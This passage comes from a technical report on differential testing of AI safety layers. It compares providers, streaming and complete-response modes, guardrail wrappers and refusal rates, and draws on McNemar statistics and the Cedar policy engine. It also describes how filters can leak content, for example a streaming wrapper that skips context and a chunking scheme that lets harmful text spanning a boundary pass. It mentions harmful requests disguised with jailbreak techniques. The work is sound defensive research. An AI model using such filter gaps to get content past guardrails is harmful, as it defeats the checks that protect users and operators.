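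Even so, a tester has to measure the noise floor on the task at hand rather than take it from a provider's documentation or another task. If the bank's old and new providers each gave the same verdict only 80% of the time when asked twice, many of the differences between them would be noise. A model that judges whether answers are refusals has the same problem if it also runs on a shared endpoint. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that their thresholds could not be met.

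### One developer, three kinds of hardware

A model can also vary when its own developer runs it. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google and aims for the same quality on all of them. As InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports, the company traced the complaints to three separate bugs:

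- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A configuration error on servers with Google's chips disrupted the choice of tokens. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious mistakes.
- A compiler bug on the same kind of chip affected the step that finds the most probable next tokens. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this problem for almost two weeks.

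The compiler bug was a miscompilation, the kind of silent error that differential testing has found in GCC and LLVM.

The bugs affected some platforms more than others. An unofficial summary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, reports that the routing error affected at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The configuration error did not affect other companies' platforms. Sending the same prompts to Anthropic and to Bedrock could therefore have exposed the strange characters that error caused, with Bedrock as the unaffected reference.

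The routing error would have been harder to catch. If a bug affects a fraction *p* of requests independently, a tester needs *n* requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, where 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.95. *n* is about 18 at the worst hour's rate of 16%, about 1,660 at 0.18%, and at least 750,000 at the rate on Vertex AI. But the requests were not independent, because once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's later requests there too. A tester who used one account could therefore have seen the fault constantly or not at all.

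Anthropic relied partly on users to find the bugs. In its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked them for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The reported symptoms don't show whether these bugs changed any refusals, and users would have been less likely to notice such a change than Thai characters in an English answer.

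Another incident came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes worse answers in its programming tool, Claude Code, and in two related products to three changes, including a system prompt instruction to give shorter answers. The changes did not affect customers who used the model through Anthropic's API, so two Anthropic products behaved differently under the same model name.

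### A developer that tests its resellers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, compares other providers of these models with its own service and publishes the results. The models are meant to work as agents, so it mainly checks tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and records whether the model calls a tool or answers in text. It calculates an F1 score, treating the decision made by Moonshot's own service as the right answer. It separately measures the share of tool calls that have a valid format.

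Moonshot first measured how consistent its own service was across several runs. Kimi K2 Thinking averaged only 76% agreement, with a low of 75.81%, so Moonshot set the pass mark for other providers at 73%. For an earlier version, K2 0905, the average was 84% and the pass mark was 80%.

| Model and endpoint, November 2025 | Agreement with the official service | Tool calls | Tool calls with a valid format |
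|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking, official | Reference | 1,958 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Together | At least 73% | 1,893 | 84.6% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 68.1% | 3,657 | 83.1% |
| K2 0905, official | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Most providers passed the first measure, but two of 13 outside deployments of K2 Thinking and two of 14 of K2 0905 fell below the threshold. Groq's tool calls were all valid, but its model often differed from the official service in when it made them, which shows why Moonshot needs both measures.

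Many of the causes were mundane. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores that users reported for K2 Thinking to wrong decoding settings. The company says it now enforces the right settings on its own service. Providers can also give the model different prompts. Moonshot's service corrected the labels of earlier tool calls before the model read them, and providers that passed the labels on unchanged could confuse the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and at first got results very different from the official service's.

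Moonshot has since expanded the verifier to six checks, which cover settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The mathematics check is included because some quantization and cache errors show up only in long answers. None of the six measures refusals or content filters.

The tool-call check would be easy to adapt to refusals, though. Calling a tool is a yes-or-no decision, much like refusing, and Moonshot already has a reference and a pass mark based on the variation in its own service. But a refusal test should also report changes from refusing to complying separately from changes in the other direction, since the F1 score weights extra and missing tool calls equally.

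### Who checks the refusals?

Most of these audits test whether the model is the right one or whether it works well. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a safety comparison. It studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to provide well-known models but don't disclose where they get them. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three in depth.

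The safety test used 150 harmful requests from two standard collections, disguised with four known jailbreak techniques. A judging model scored how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 1. The resellers' scores differed from the official services' scores in both directions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three resellers scored lower than Google, with a gap of about 0.23 in one test where Google scored 0.90. For GPT-5 mini, one reseller scored 0.04 where OpenAI scored 0.02. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is double, but a difference of 0.02 on 100 requests could easily be noise.

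The Gemini result is more informative, because a fingerprinting tool identified the model correctly at all three resellers. Model Equality Testing also found no difference on competition mathematics at any of them, but it found a difference at all three on both sets of harmful requests. A tester who checked only the model's identity and its answers to mathematics problems would have missed the difference on harmful requests.

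The nature of the difference is less clear. The score depends on how useful a harmful answer is, so a reseller with generally worse answers will seem safer. The same endpoints scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's service, which suggests a general fault rather than a stricter filter. Counting refusals and blocks separately would have helped distinguish the two.

The fingerprinting results also need caution. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed the tool's test. Zhang and colleagues measured the tool's false-alarm rate at 3% on endpoints they had built themselves, but Fang and colleagues got false alarms on 5 of 16 models. At the higher rate, testing 24 endpoints with nothing wrong would produce seven or eight false alarms.

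Weidener and colleagues counted refusals on 141 biology prompts across 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. The researchers think this reflects Anthropic's service more than the models' weights, partly because nearly all the refusals fell under one reason code and changing the system prompt made little difference. However, a model with firmly trained refusals could produce the same pattern. The researchers reached some models directly and others through Bedrock or OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, but they did not test the same model through two routes. Sending the same prompts to Claude through Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Vertex AI would have directly tested their explanation.

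No published audit appears to have sent the same safety prompts to one model through several authorised providers and recorded the model's refusals separately from the providers' filter verdicts. Methods exist to test whether changing providers would alter what the bank's assistant blocks, but without such an audit the question remains open.

Model Equality Testing, for instance, can use any automatic check on an answer as its measure of similarity. If the check is whether the model refused, the distance becomes the average over all prompts *x* of

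(*r*_P(*x*) − *r*_Q(*x*))²

where *r*_P and *r*_Q are the refusal rates of the reference and the provider on that prompt. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling out, as they can in an overall refusal rate. The drawback is that a yes-or-no check discards most of the information in an answer, so it may need more samples to detect a change.

Finding the cause of a difference is easiest with open weights. A tester can run the published model without any filter and compare it with a provider's endpoint, although precision and prompt templates still have to match. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned errors on sensitive questions about Taiwan, and interprets these errors as a filter acting before the model. But the study accessed every model through cloud services and had no unfiltered run to compare them with, so it could not fully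 separate filters from trained behaviour.

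## Designing a differential test for a safety layer

The bank can use the same procedure whether it plans to change providers, turn on streaming or move some work to bulk jobs. Most of its techniques are published, though usually for other purposes. The rest is an original synthesis that still needs to be tried on a real product.

| Step | Published basis | Original synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the delivered text, verdict and action | Liao checks detection and action separately | Treating the execution mode as an input to the safety layer |
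| 2. Run replay tests, then live tests | Some guardrail products accept recorded answers | The order, and swapping recorded answers between modes |
| 3. State the relations | Metamorphic testing supplies the general form | The four relations for safety layers |
| 4. Choose the inputs | Canaries, contrasting pairs and live traffic all have precedents | Using all three together |
| 5. Choose the modes | Pairwise testing | The choice of settings |
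| 6. Shrink the failing case and locate the fault | McKeeman shrank failing programs | Shrinking the settings too, and reading the logs stage by stage |

### Step 1: log the text, the verdict and the action

For testing purposes, a safety layer is a function:

*f*(*x*, *y*, *m*) = (*d*, *v*, *a*)

Here *x* is the user's request, *y* is the model's answer, and *m* is the mode, which includes every setting the tester varies. The function returns the delivered text *d*, the detector's verdict *v* (such as "match" or "clear"), and the action *a* that the wrapper then took.

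Amazon Bedrock can return all three separately. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes how to run a guardrail on any text without calling a model. In one example, the guardrail finds a forbidden topic, which calls for a block, and a person's name, which calls for masking. The user gets only the preset message, so a tester who logged only that message could not tell whether the name detector had worked. If the guardrail takes no action, it returns an empty list of outputs, which means that the original text can go out unchanged. A test script that treats the empty list as an empty response would wrongly record that nothing was delivered.

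Sometimes one company's system produces the verdict and another's acts on it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes checks that return only severity and confidence scores, leaving the customer's application to decide whether to block, pass, retry or log. If the application used different thresholds for streaming and non-streaming responses, the same AWS scores could lead to different actions.

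A product's own logs may not be enough for a differential test. NVIDIA's *Streaming Responses* explains that one of the two engines in NeMo Guardrails computes the requested log for a stream and then discards it instead of returning it to the caller. The other engine silently ignores all logging options when streaming, including some that it rejects with an error in complete-response mode.

Adding logging to the layer itself is safer. A few lines of code around the detector can record each text it receives and each result it returns, and a few more at the exit can record what leaves and when. The log should also include the version and settings of every component.

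### Step 2: replay tests before live tests

In a replay test, every mode receives the same recorded answer, so if the detector is a fixed rule, any discrepancy between modes must come from the wrapper. If the detector is a classifier, the tester should first replay the answer several times in one mode to see whether the verdict is stable.

NeMo Guardrails lets a developer replay a stream by supplying stored text in place of the model's output, and it applies its output checks as usual. NVIDIA lists testing as one reason to do this. Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail also accepts stored text, but it bypasses the customer's own streaming code, where the fault might be.

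The recording has to preserve how the answer was split into pieces when it arrived, because some wrappers count pieces when they divide a stream into chunks. The test can also usefully replay the same text split in different ways, such as one token per piece, five tokens per piece, and the whole answer in one piece. The split should change the outcome only where the documentation says it can.

Replay also saves money because it doesn't call the models again. Jing and colleagues recorded decisions by three guardrail models on 1,215 requests, then used them to work out the results of fifteen arrangements in which the models reviewed each request alone or one after another. When gpt-oss-safeguard reviewed requests after Qwen3.5-27B, it rejected the only one that Qwen had incorrectly approved, but it also rejected 171 legitimate requests that Qwen had allowed.

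Live tests, in which the model generates new responses, can reveal faults that replay misses, but batching and random sampling also affect their results.

| | Replay test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The request, the answer and its pieces | The request |
| What it can find | Skipped checks, lost context, verdicts that lead to no action, different behaviour when a guardrail fails | All of these, plus altered prompts, hidden instructions, provider filters and changes in the model's refusals |
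| What it cannot find | Anything that happens before or during generation | The cause of a difference, without further tests |

*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) compares three ways of controlling the answers of a business assistant that runs on Claude Sonnet 4: a prompt alone, an added filter, and a gate that replaces any answer in the wrong format. Without the gate, violations reached the reader. Keeping the model fixed makes the comparison fairer, but the same model can still write different text each time.

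Replaying recorded answers in both modes can show whether a difference in results comes from the model's text or from the wrapper. Suppose that in a live test, complete-response mode blocks answer A and streaming mode delivers answer B. The tester then replays both answers in both modes. If both modes block A and deliver B, the model's text explains the difference. If streaming mode delivers A while complete-response mode blocks it, the wrapper treats the same text differently. Both causes can be present at once, and the four results will show that too. The tester needs statistics to decide how many times to repeat a live test before counting a difference between modes as evidence.

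### Step 3: four relations

The tester should write the relations down, with any exceptions, before running the tests.

| Relation | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Equal verdicts on equal text | If a detector receives the same text in two modes, it returns the same verdict |
| Nothing after a block | Once the wrapper blocks an answer, no more of that answer leaves |
| No extra text in a stream | If complete-response mode withholds a passage, the stream withholds it too, apart from documented exceptions |
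| Same behaviour on failure | If a guardrail fails in the same way in two modes, both deliver the answer or both stop it |

The relation requires equal verdicts only when the detector received the same text in both modes. If the detector checked a whole answer in one mode and half of it in the other, a difference in verdicts does not break the relation. The tester can then give the detector identical text in both modes to check whether the detector caused the difference.

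A tester can check the rule against sending text after a block in a single run, without comparing it to a second mode, so the check can expose a fault that every mode shares. The tester should record when text leaves the layer, because text sent before the block may arrive after it on a slow network.

Exceptions for streams should be as exact as the documentation permits. Under NVIDIA's documented defaults for NeMo Guardrails, the user may already have 400 tokens when the second check finds a violation. The tester can allow those 400 and still report a fault if token 401 reaches the user. A broad exception makes the relation useless. For example, Portkey's checks run after a stream has ended, so the documented exception covers the whole answer and no stream could violate the relation.

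This relation also detects faults in only one direction. It would have missed the LiteLLM fault in which complete responses skipped a guardrail that streams applied, because the stream delivered less text than the complete response. Canaries can catch such faults because the tester knows what every mode should do with them.

To test how the safety layer handles a detector failure, the tester replaces the detector with a short program that times out, returns an error or sends an unreadable reply. Streaming needs at least two versions of this test, one in which the first check fails and one in which a later check fails after some text has been sent. The log should record "no verdict" separately from "unsafe", since Jing and colleagues found that an unusable review can look just like a correct denial. Differences in failure handling may be deliberate. For example, API7 documents that some streaming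 paths in its AISIX gateway handle an incomplete check more strictly than the customer's settings specify, or in a fixed way.

### Step 4: canaries, near-misses and ordinary traffic

The tester should start with canaries because their correct outcome is known. Each rule and each action needs at least one, such as a made-up e-mail address that the guardrail should mask or an invented project name that it should block. The tester should also try each canary at different positions in the answer, because one at the start may never cross a chunk boundary, and one at the end may be the only way to find out whether the guardrail checks the last, incomplete chunk.

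A near-miss resembles a canary, but the safety layer should let it through. For a filter that looks for e-mail addresses, it could be "meet @ noon". For one that looks for valid card numbers, it could be a sixteen-digit order number that fails the card companies' checksum. For a classifier, it could be a harmless request that sounds dangerous. Without near-misses, a mode that blocks everything would pass every canary test.

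Ordinary traffic contains cases that nobody would think to invent. AWS used it to test a replacement for the engine that decides, a billion times per second, whether customers' requests may reach their data. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how the team first used generated inputs to compare the old engine with a simple executable specification of the new one, and found 13 differences. The team still worried about rare cases, so it ran both engines on production requests and compared their decisions.

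This is called shadow testing, and it exposed seven more mismatches. In one, the new engine ignored milliseconds when comparing times, which occasionally changed the decision. The team began with 0.1% of samples and gradually moved to all of them. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples, and AWS put it into service in 2024.

The bank could do something similar with replay. Each time the assistant produced a complete answer, a background program could pass the same text through the streaming code, log the result and discard the output. Customers would notice nothing, and the bank wouldn't pay for extra answers, only for any extra classifier calls. It would also have to protect the personal data in the logs.

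### Step 5: cover every pair of settings

A product can have too many modes to test all of them. Suppose the bank varies how it delivers answers (three options) and four other settings (two options each). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Running a thousand inputs in each would take 48,000 tests.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most software failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and nearly all need at most six. A tester can therefore find many faults without trying every combination. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, defines pairwise testing as testing in which every possible pair of values appears in at least one test.

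For the bank's 48 combinations, six runs are enough:

| Run | Delivery | Provider | Guardrail's action | Where the bank names the guardrail | Several guardrails run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | A | Block | Request | One at a time |
| 2 | Complete | B | Mask | Model settings | In parallel |
| 3 | Streamed | A | Block | Model settings | In parallel |
| 4 | Streamed | B | Mask | Request | One at a time |
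| 5 | Bulk | A | Mask | Request | In parallel |
| 6 | Bulk | B | Block | Model settings | One at a time |

To check the table, start with delivery. Each delivery method appears in two runs, and those runs have opposite values in every other column. They therefore cover all 24 pairs that include a delivery method. The other 24 pairs combine two of the remaining settings:

| Settings | Runs that cover the four pairs |
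|---|---|
| Provider and action | A and block: 1, 3. A and mask: 5. B and block: 6. B and mask: 2, 4 |
| Provider and where named | A and request: 1, 5. A and model: 3. B and request: 4. B and model: 2, 6 |
| Provider and order | A and one at a time: 1. A and parallel: 3, 5. B and one at a time: 4, 6. B and parallel: 2 |
| Action and where named | Block and request: 1. Block and model: 3, 6. Mask and request: 4, 5. Mask and model: 2 |
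| Action and order | Block and one at a time: 1, 6. Block and parallel: 3. Mask and one at a time: 4. Mask and parallel: 2, 5 |
| Where named and order | Request and one at a time: 1, 4. Request and parallel: 5. Model and one at a time: 6. Model and parallel: 2, 3 |

At least six runs are needed, because three delivery methods and two providers make six pairs, and each run can cover only one of them. The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Twenty settings of ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but fewer than 200 runs can cover every pair of values from different settings.

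Two problems from real products show how this works. LiteLLM skipped guardrails on complete responses if the customer had named the guardrails only in the model's settings. Only run 2 tests that combination. NeMo Guardrails does not apply masking to streams, and only run 4 combines masking with streaming. A tester who tried only runs 1 and 3, which both block, would have missed both problems.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings are combined. For example, none of the six runs combines streaming, masking and parallel guardrails. Covering every set of three values would take at least 15 runs, still far fewer than 48. NIST reports that in several studies, covering combinations of four to six settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found. If one combination matters more than the rest, such as the one the bank uses for most of its customers,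 the tester should add it to the runs.

The table also needs adjusting if the product doesn't support some pair of settings. For example, AWS's bulk jobs exclude tool calling, so a table with a "tools on or off" column would include an impossible run that combines bulk jobs with tools on.

Any two of these runs differ in several settings, so a difference in their delivered text could have several causes. Runs 1 and 4 should deliver different text, because one blocks and the other masks. It is better to compare each run with the known outcomes for the canaries and near-misses, and for ordinary traffic to compare only the runs' verdicts. Once a run fails, the tester can look for the setting responsible.

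### Step 6: shrink the case and locate the fault

NIST's *Our Research Program* calls this search "fault localization". A simple method, similar to how McKeeman shrank programs, is to change one setting at a time to its value in a run that passed and keep the change if the failure persists. The failure depends on the settings that still have their original values at the end. The tester then shortens the recorded answer in the same way, one piece at a time.

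The next task is to read the two modes' logs in the order of processing and find where they first differ:

- If the detector received different text, the fault is in the code that prepares the text.
- If it received the same text and returned different verdicts, the detector or its settings differ.
- If the verdicts match and the actions don't, the fault is in the code that turns a verdict into an action.
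- If the actions match and the delivered text doesn't, the fault is in the delivery code.

The shortened case should then be added to the product's regular tests, so that they catch the fault if it returns. Liao recommends using canary contracts the same way.

### A wrapper that forgets its context

The following invented wrapper has two modes. Complete-response mode checks the whole answer. Streaming mode divides the answer into chunks of six pieces, sends each chunk that passes, and is supposed to carry the last two pieces of each chunk into the next check.

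```
complete(pieces):
    text = join(pieces)
    if detector(text) == "match":
        return delivered = "", verdict = "match", action = "block"
    return delivered = text, verdict = "clear", action = "deliver"
```

stream(pieces, chunk_size = 6, context_size = 2):
    context = []
    sent = []
    for chunk in split(pieces, chunk_size):
        if detector(join(context + chunk)) == "match":
            return delivered = join(sent), verdict = "match", action = "block"
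        sent = sent + chunk      # send this chunk to the user
        # missing: context = last context_size pieces of chunk
    return delivered = join(sent), verdict = "clear", action = "deliver"
```

The programmer forgot the line that updates `context`, so it stays empty. The code still checks every chunk and has a `context_size` setting, so it looks reasonable at a glance.

The detector looks for the canary `canary@example.com`. For the replay test, the tester records an answer in twelve pieces, shown here with bars between them:

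The | payment | went | to | canary | @example | .com | on | 3 | May | at | noon

The logs below include a third column for the repaired stream.

| Log entry | Complete | Stream with the fault | Stream after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces the detector received | 1–12 | 1–6, then 7–12 | 1–6, then 5–12 |
| Verdicts | Match | Clear, clear | Clear, match |
| Actions | Block | Deliver, deliver | Deliver, block |
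| Delivered text | None | The whole answer | "The payment went to canary@example" |

Complete-response mode withheld the answer but the faulty stream delivered it, which violates the relation on extra text. The equal-verdict relation still holds because the detector never received the same text in the two modes. The logs first differ in the pieces that the detector received. The second streamed check started at piece 7 instead of piece 5, which makes the missing line easy to find.

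The tester can learn more by shrinking the case. The failure remains when pieces 8 to 12 are deleted, but deleting any of the first four pieces removes it, because the canary then fits inside the first chunk. Replacing those four words with others changes nothing, so the failure depends on the canary's position rather than the sentence's wording. Changing `context_size` from 2 to 0 also has no effect, which is suspicious because that setting is supposed to prevent this failure.

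A single canary could easily have missed the fault. A canary of *L* pieces crosses a chunk boundary at *L* − 1 of every *c* starting positions, where *c* is the chunk size. In this wrapper that is two positions in six. With chunks of 200 pieces it would be two in 200, and a tester who placed 100 canaries at random would have a 63% chance of placing any across a boundary. The tester would find the fault every time by moving the canary across one boundary a piece at a time.

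The two modes still differ after the repair. The stream sends "canary@example", most of the address, before the second check. If the documentation says that chunks go out as soon as they pass, the difference is permitted, though the bank might object. The wrapper could avoid it by holding back the last two pieces of each chunk until the next check, so that the user would see only "The payment went to".

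Some products leave out the overlap on purpose. TrueFoundry documents that its gateway splits long text into non-overlapping chunks of at most 9,500 characters before sending them to Microsoft's content filter. The gateway tries to cut between paragraphs or sentences, so it would rarely split an e-mail address, but a passage that is harmful only when read across the cut could still get through. A canary test would show how the gateway behaves, but only its documentation can show that the behaviour is intended.

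### Cedar: testing a policy engine against a simple model

The closest precedent for this kind of test is Cedar, Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what. An application sends Cedar a request, such as "may this user open this list?", and it returns "allow" or "deny". It allows a request if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Like a guardrail, Cedar has to make the right decision, even though its output may not show when a decision is wrong.

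*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote the engine twice. The production version is in Rust, a language suited to fast, secure software. The other is a short model in Lean, a language that also supports computer-checked proofs. The decision-making code takes 897 lines in Lean and 4,877 in Rust. The team proved several properties of the model, including that a satisfied "forbid" rule always leads to a denial. They then generated millions of random rules and requests and compared the two versions' answers.

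The team found ten bugs by comparing the production code with the model. They found another eleven by testing properties of the code directly, mostly in parts that had no model.

| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Production decisions against the model | 6 |
| Production validator, which checks rules for errors before use, against the model | 4 |
| Printing a rule and reading it back | 6 |
| Formatting a rule and reading it back | 2 |
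| Running rules that the validator had accepted | 3 |

Writing the proofs exposed four more bugs. One of them could make the validator run forever, and random testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

A disagreement did not always mean that the production code was wrong. The model once rejected `::`, a valid internet address that the Rust version accepted. In another case, the two versions measured the length of a string in different units. The developers decided that any choice of unit would confuse users, and eventually dropped the feature. Testers of a safety layer should expect some discrepancies like this, where nobody has decided what the right behaviour is.

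Generating good inputs took several attempts. When the team generated rules and requests independently, most rules referred to things that didn't exist, so the tests mainly exercised error-handling code. The team then generated a description of the data first, followed by rules and requests that fit it. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in one typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

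Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators were unlikely to produce, three involved malformed rules or data descriptions that the generators did not produce, and three were in functions that the tests never called. More computing time might have exposed the first three, but not the other six.

Amazon still develops Cedar this way. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) describes writing and proving models of five tools for analysing Cedar rules in one working day. Developers use these models to test the production versions of the tools. The work was this fast because Torlak had already proved a large set of parts correct, so a team starting from nothing will probably need longer.

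### When to use a simple reference checker

A reference checker for a safety layer would be a short program that takes the request and the recorded answer and returns the correct verdict, action and delivered text. It can be slow because it runs only in tests, though it may not be. In Disselkoen and colleagues' tests, the Lean model took a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

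A reference checker shares less code with the system under test than a second production mode does, so it can expose faults that all production modes share. When it disagrees with a mode, the tester also has a better idea which one is wrong, because the checker's page of simple code is much easier to check than a streaming gateway.

It works best for policies that a programmer can state exactly, such as "mask every e-mail address" or "allow refunds only under an active delegation". Jing and colleagues used Cedar and a similar engine, OpenFGA, to label 1,594 requests automatically. Qwen3.5-27B matched the engines' labels on 99.1% of the 1,215 requests used for testing. Its only incorrect approval let a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it, which the rules did not allow. Comparing two modes of that model might not have revealed this mistake.

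No short program can define hate speech or dangerous advice, so a tester cannot write a full reference checker for such policies. The tester can still write a reference for the wrapper, the code that calls the classifier and acts on its verdicts. This reference would pass the recorded answer to the same classifier in the chunks that the documentation describes, wait for each verdict and apply the documented action. Comparing the wrapper with this reference would have exposed the Drupal function that always returned "pass" and the LiteLLM function that labelled answers as input. A comparison between modes could miss both. Neither bug involved the classifier's own judgement, and the reference would not find a phrase that the classifier fails to recognise.

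Comparing two production modes is still the better choice when the aim is to preserve existing behaviour. Chakarov and colleagues treated AWS's old engine as the standard because customers depended on what it actually did, and they corrected their specification whenever it differed from the engine. If the bank changes providers and wants its customers to notice no difference, it should use its current assistant as the reference, even where that assistant makes mistakes. If it wants to know whether the assistant follows its privacy policy, it should write the reference checker.

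## Telling a fault from noise or a permitted difference

Suppose the bank sends 5,000 harmful requests through its assistant in complete-response and streaming modes, and its test program reports 30 discrepancies. Some may be faults. Others may come from random variation, scoring mistakes or behaviour that the vendor documents. The tester can sort them with five questions:

1. **Does it repeat?** Run the same request several more times in each mode.
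2. **Does it exceed the noise floor?** Compare the number of flips between modes with the number within each mode.
3. **Is it an artifact of the scorer?** Read both answers without knowing which mode produced which.
4. **Is the difference documented?** Check the vendor's description of each mode.
5. **Which side is wrong?** Compare both outcomes with the product's policy.

In a replay test with a rule-based detector, the tester can skip the first three questions.

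A live test needs reruns in each mode. Suppose the assistant refuses a request five times out of five in one mode and complies five times out of five in the other. If the mode made no difference, all five refusals would fall in the same mode in only 2 of 252 arrangements, or 0.8% of the time. With two runs per mode and two refusals in total, the chance would be one in three. The run that first revealed the flip shouldn't count, because the tester picked the request for having flipped. Alternating between modes keeps a busy period on the server from affecting only one of them.

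A discrepancy that repeats can still be a scoring error. Moshood and colleagues reran altered prompts that had apparently turned refusals into compliance. Automatic judges labelled about 80% of the new answers as compliant, but human reviewers had confirmed only 6% of the original cases. Scoring errors also accounted for most of the apparent flips that Kadadekar's reviewer read. In a separate test, Kadadekar's judging model saw only the prompt and the answer, so its labels could not be biased by knowing the batching condition. Human reviewers should also see only the prompt and the answer.

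### Measuring the noise floor

Before comparing complete and streamed answers, the tester runs each mode against itself to measure the noise floor. If complete answers flip on 1.2% of requests between runs and streamed answers flip on 1.4%, a flip rate of 1.3% between the modes is unremarkable, but a rate of 4% needs an explanation.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. Repeating the test changed whether the answer was right on 1.31% of them. Switching to a different serving program, a different type of chip, or one chip instead of eight changed it on 2.4% to 2.8%, though in theory none of these should matter.

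The bank needs a separate noise floor for each model and kind of request. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how models count, the spread between repeated runs ranged from 0.19% for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47% for Kimi K3 in another. Three repeats were too few to give a stable estimate for any single combination of model and condition, so the study pooled 18 combinations. A pooled floor is steadier, but it will be too low for the noisiest model.

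Two runs are too few to show whether the floor is stable. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) estimated its floor from two runs and acknowledges that a bad period on the gateway during one of them would look like ordinary randomness. One of its reference figures also mixed noise with a change in settings. The bank should spread several runs over different times and keep the settings fixed.

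*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a judging model's output also varied between runs, even with its version fixed, but that the choice of prompts added more uncertainty to a leaderboard than the judge did. Rerunning a few prompts many times therefore cannot replace testing more prompts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. Comparing two models question by question also helps, because both face the same easy and hard questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison could rule out chance. Pairing by question reduced this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with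 averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

### Which way do the flips go?

A comparison of execution modes is naturally paired, because every request goes through both. Suppose that after the tester removes the scoring errors, ten flips remain among the bank's 5,000 harmful requests:

| | Streaming refused | Streaming complied |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete-response mode refused** | 4,900 | 9 |
| **Complete-response mode complied** | 1 | 90 |

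McNemar's test uses only the flips. If neither mode is safer, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction, *c* in the other and *n* = *b* + *c*, the exact two-sided *p*-value is twice the probability of getting min(*b*, *c*) or fewer heads in *n* tosses:

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, min(*b*, *c*))] / 2ⁿ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tosses from *n*. (If *b* = *c*, *p* is 1.) For nine flips against one, this gives 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024, or about 0.02. Equally safe modes would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in fifty. Eight against two would give 0.11, which is weak evidence. Five flips, all in the same direction, give 0.06, so at least six are needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

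*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated the exact test's false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios. The rate averaged 2%, well below the 5% the test allows. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from *p*. In the bank's example, that lowers *p* from 0.021 to 0.012. The mid-*p* version has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, but its rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios.

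Both versions assume that the flips are independent. If ten rewordings of one request all flip together, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction significantly outnumber flips in the other. Kübler and colleagues compared two low-precision versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. One changed the score on 8.71% of questions with no significant loss of accuracy. The other changed it on 9.03% and was clearly less accurate (*p* ≈ 0.00002). The researchers therefore prefer to test the direction of flips rather than count them. They argue that the count has no principled baseline because harmless changes also cause flips.

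For a safety layer, the total number of flips still matters, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out. With 50 flips each way, McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 1. The noise-floor runs can supply a baseline for how many flips to expect from noise. With at least two runs per mode, the tester can shuffle the mode labels among each request's runs and count how often the excess of between-mode flips over within-mode flips is at least as large as the one observed.

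### The cost of rare flips

As with Anthropic's routing error, the rarer the flips, the more prompts a tester needs to see one. At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%, a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip in *n* independent prompts requires

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0016) ≈ 1,870 prompts

and one flip says almost nothing about direction. The tester would need about 3,750 prompts to expect six flips and 6,250 to expect ten. A test of 500 prompts with no flips is compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%.

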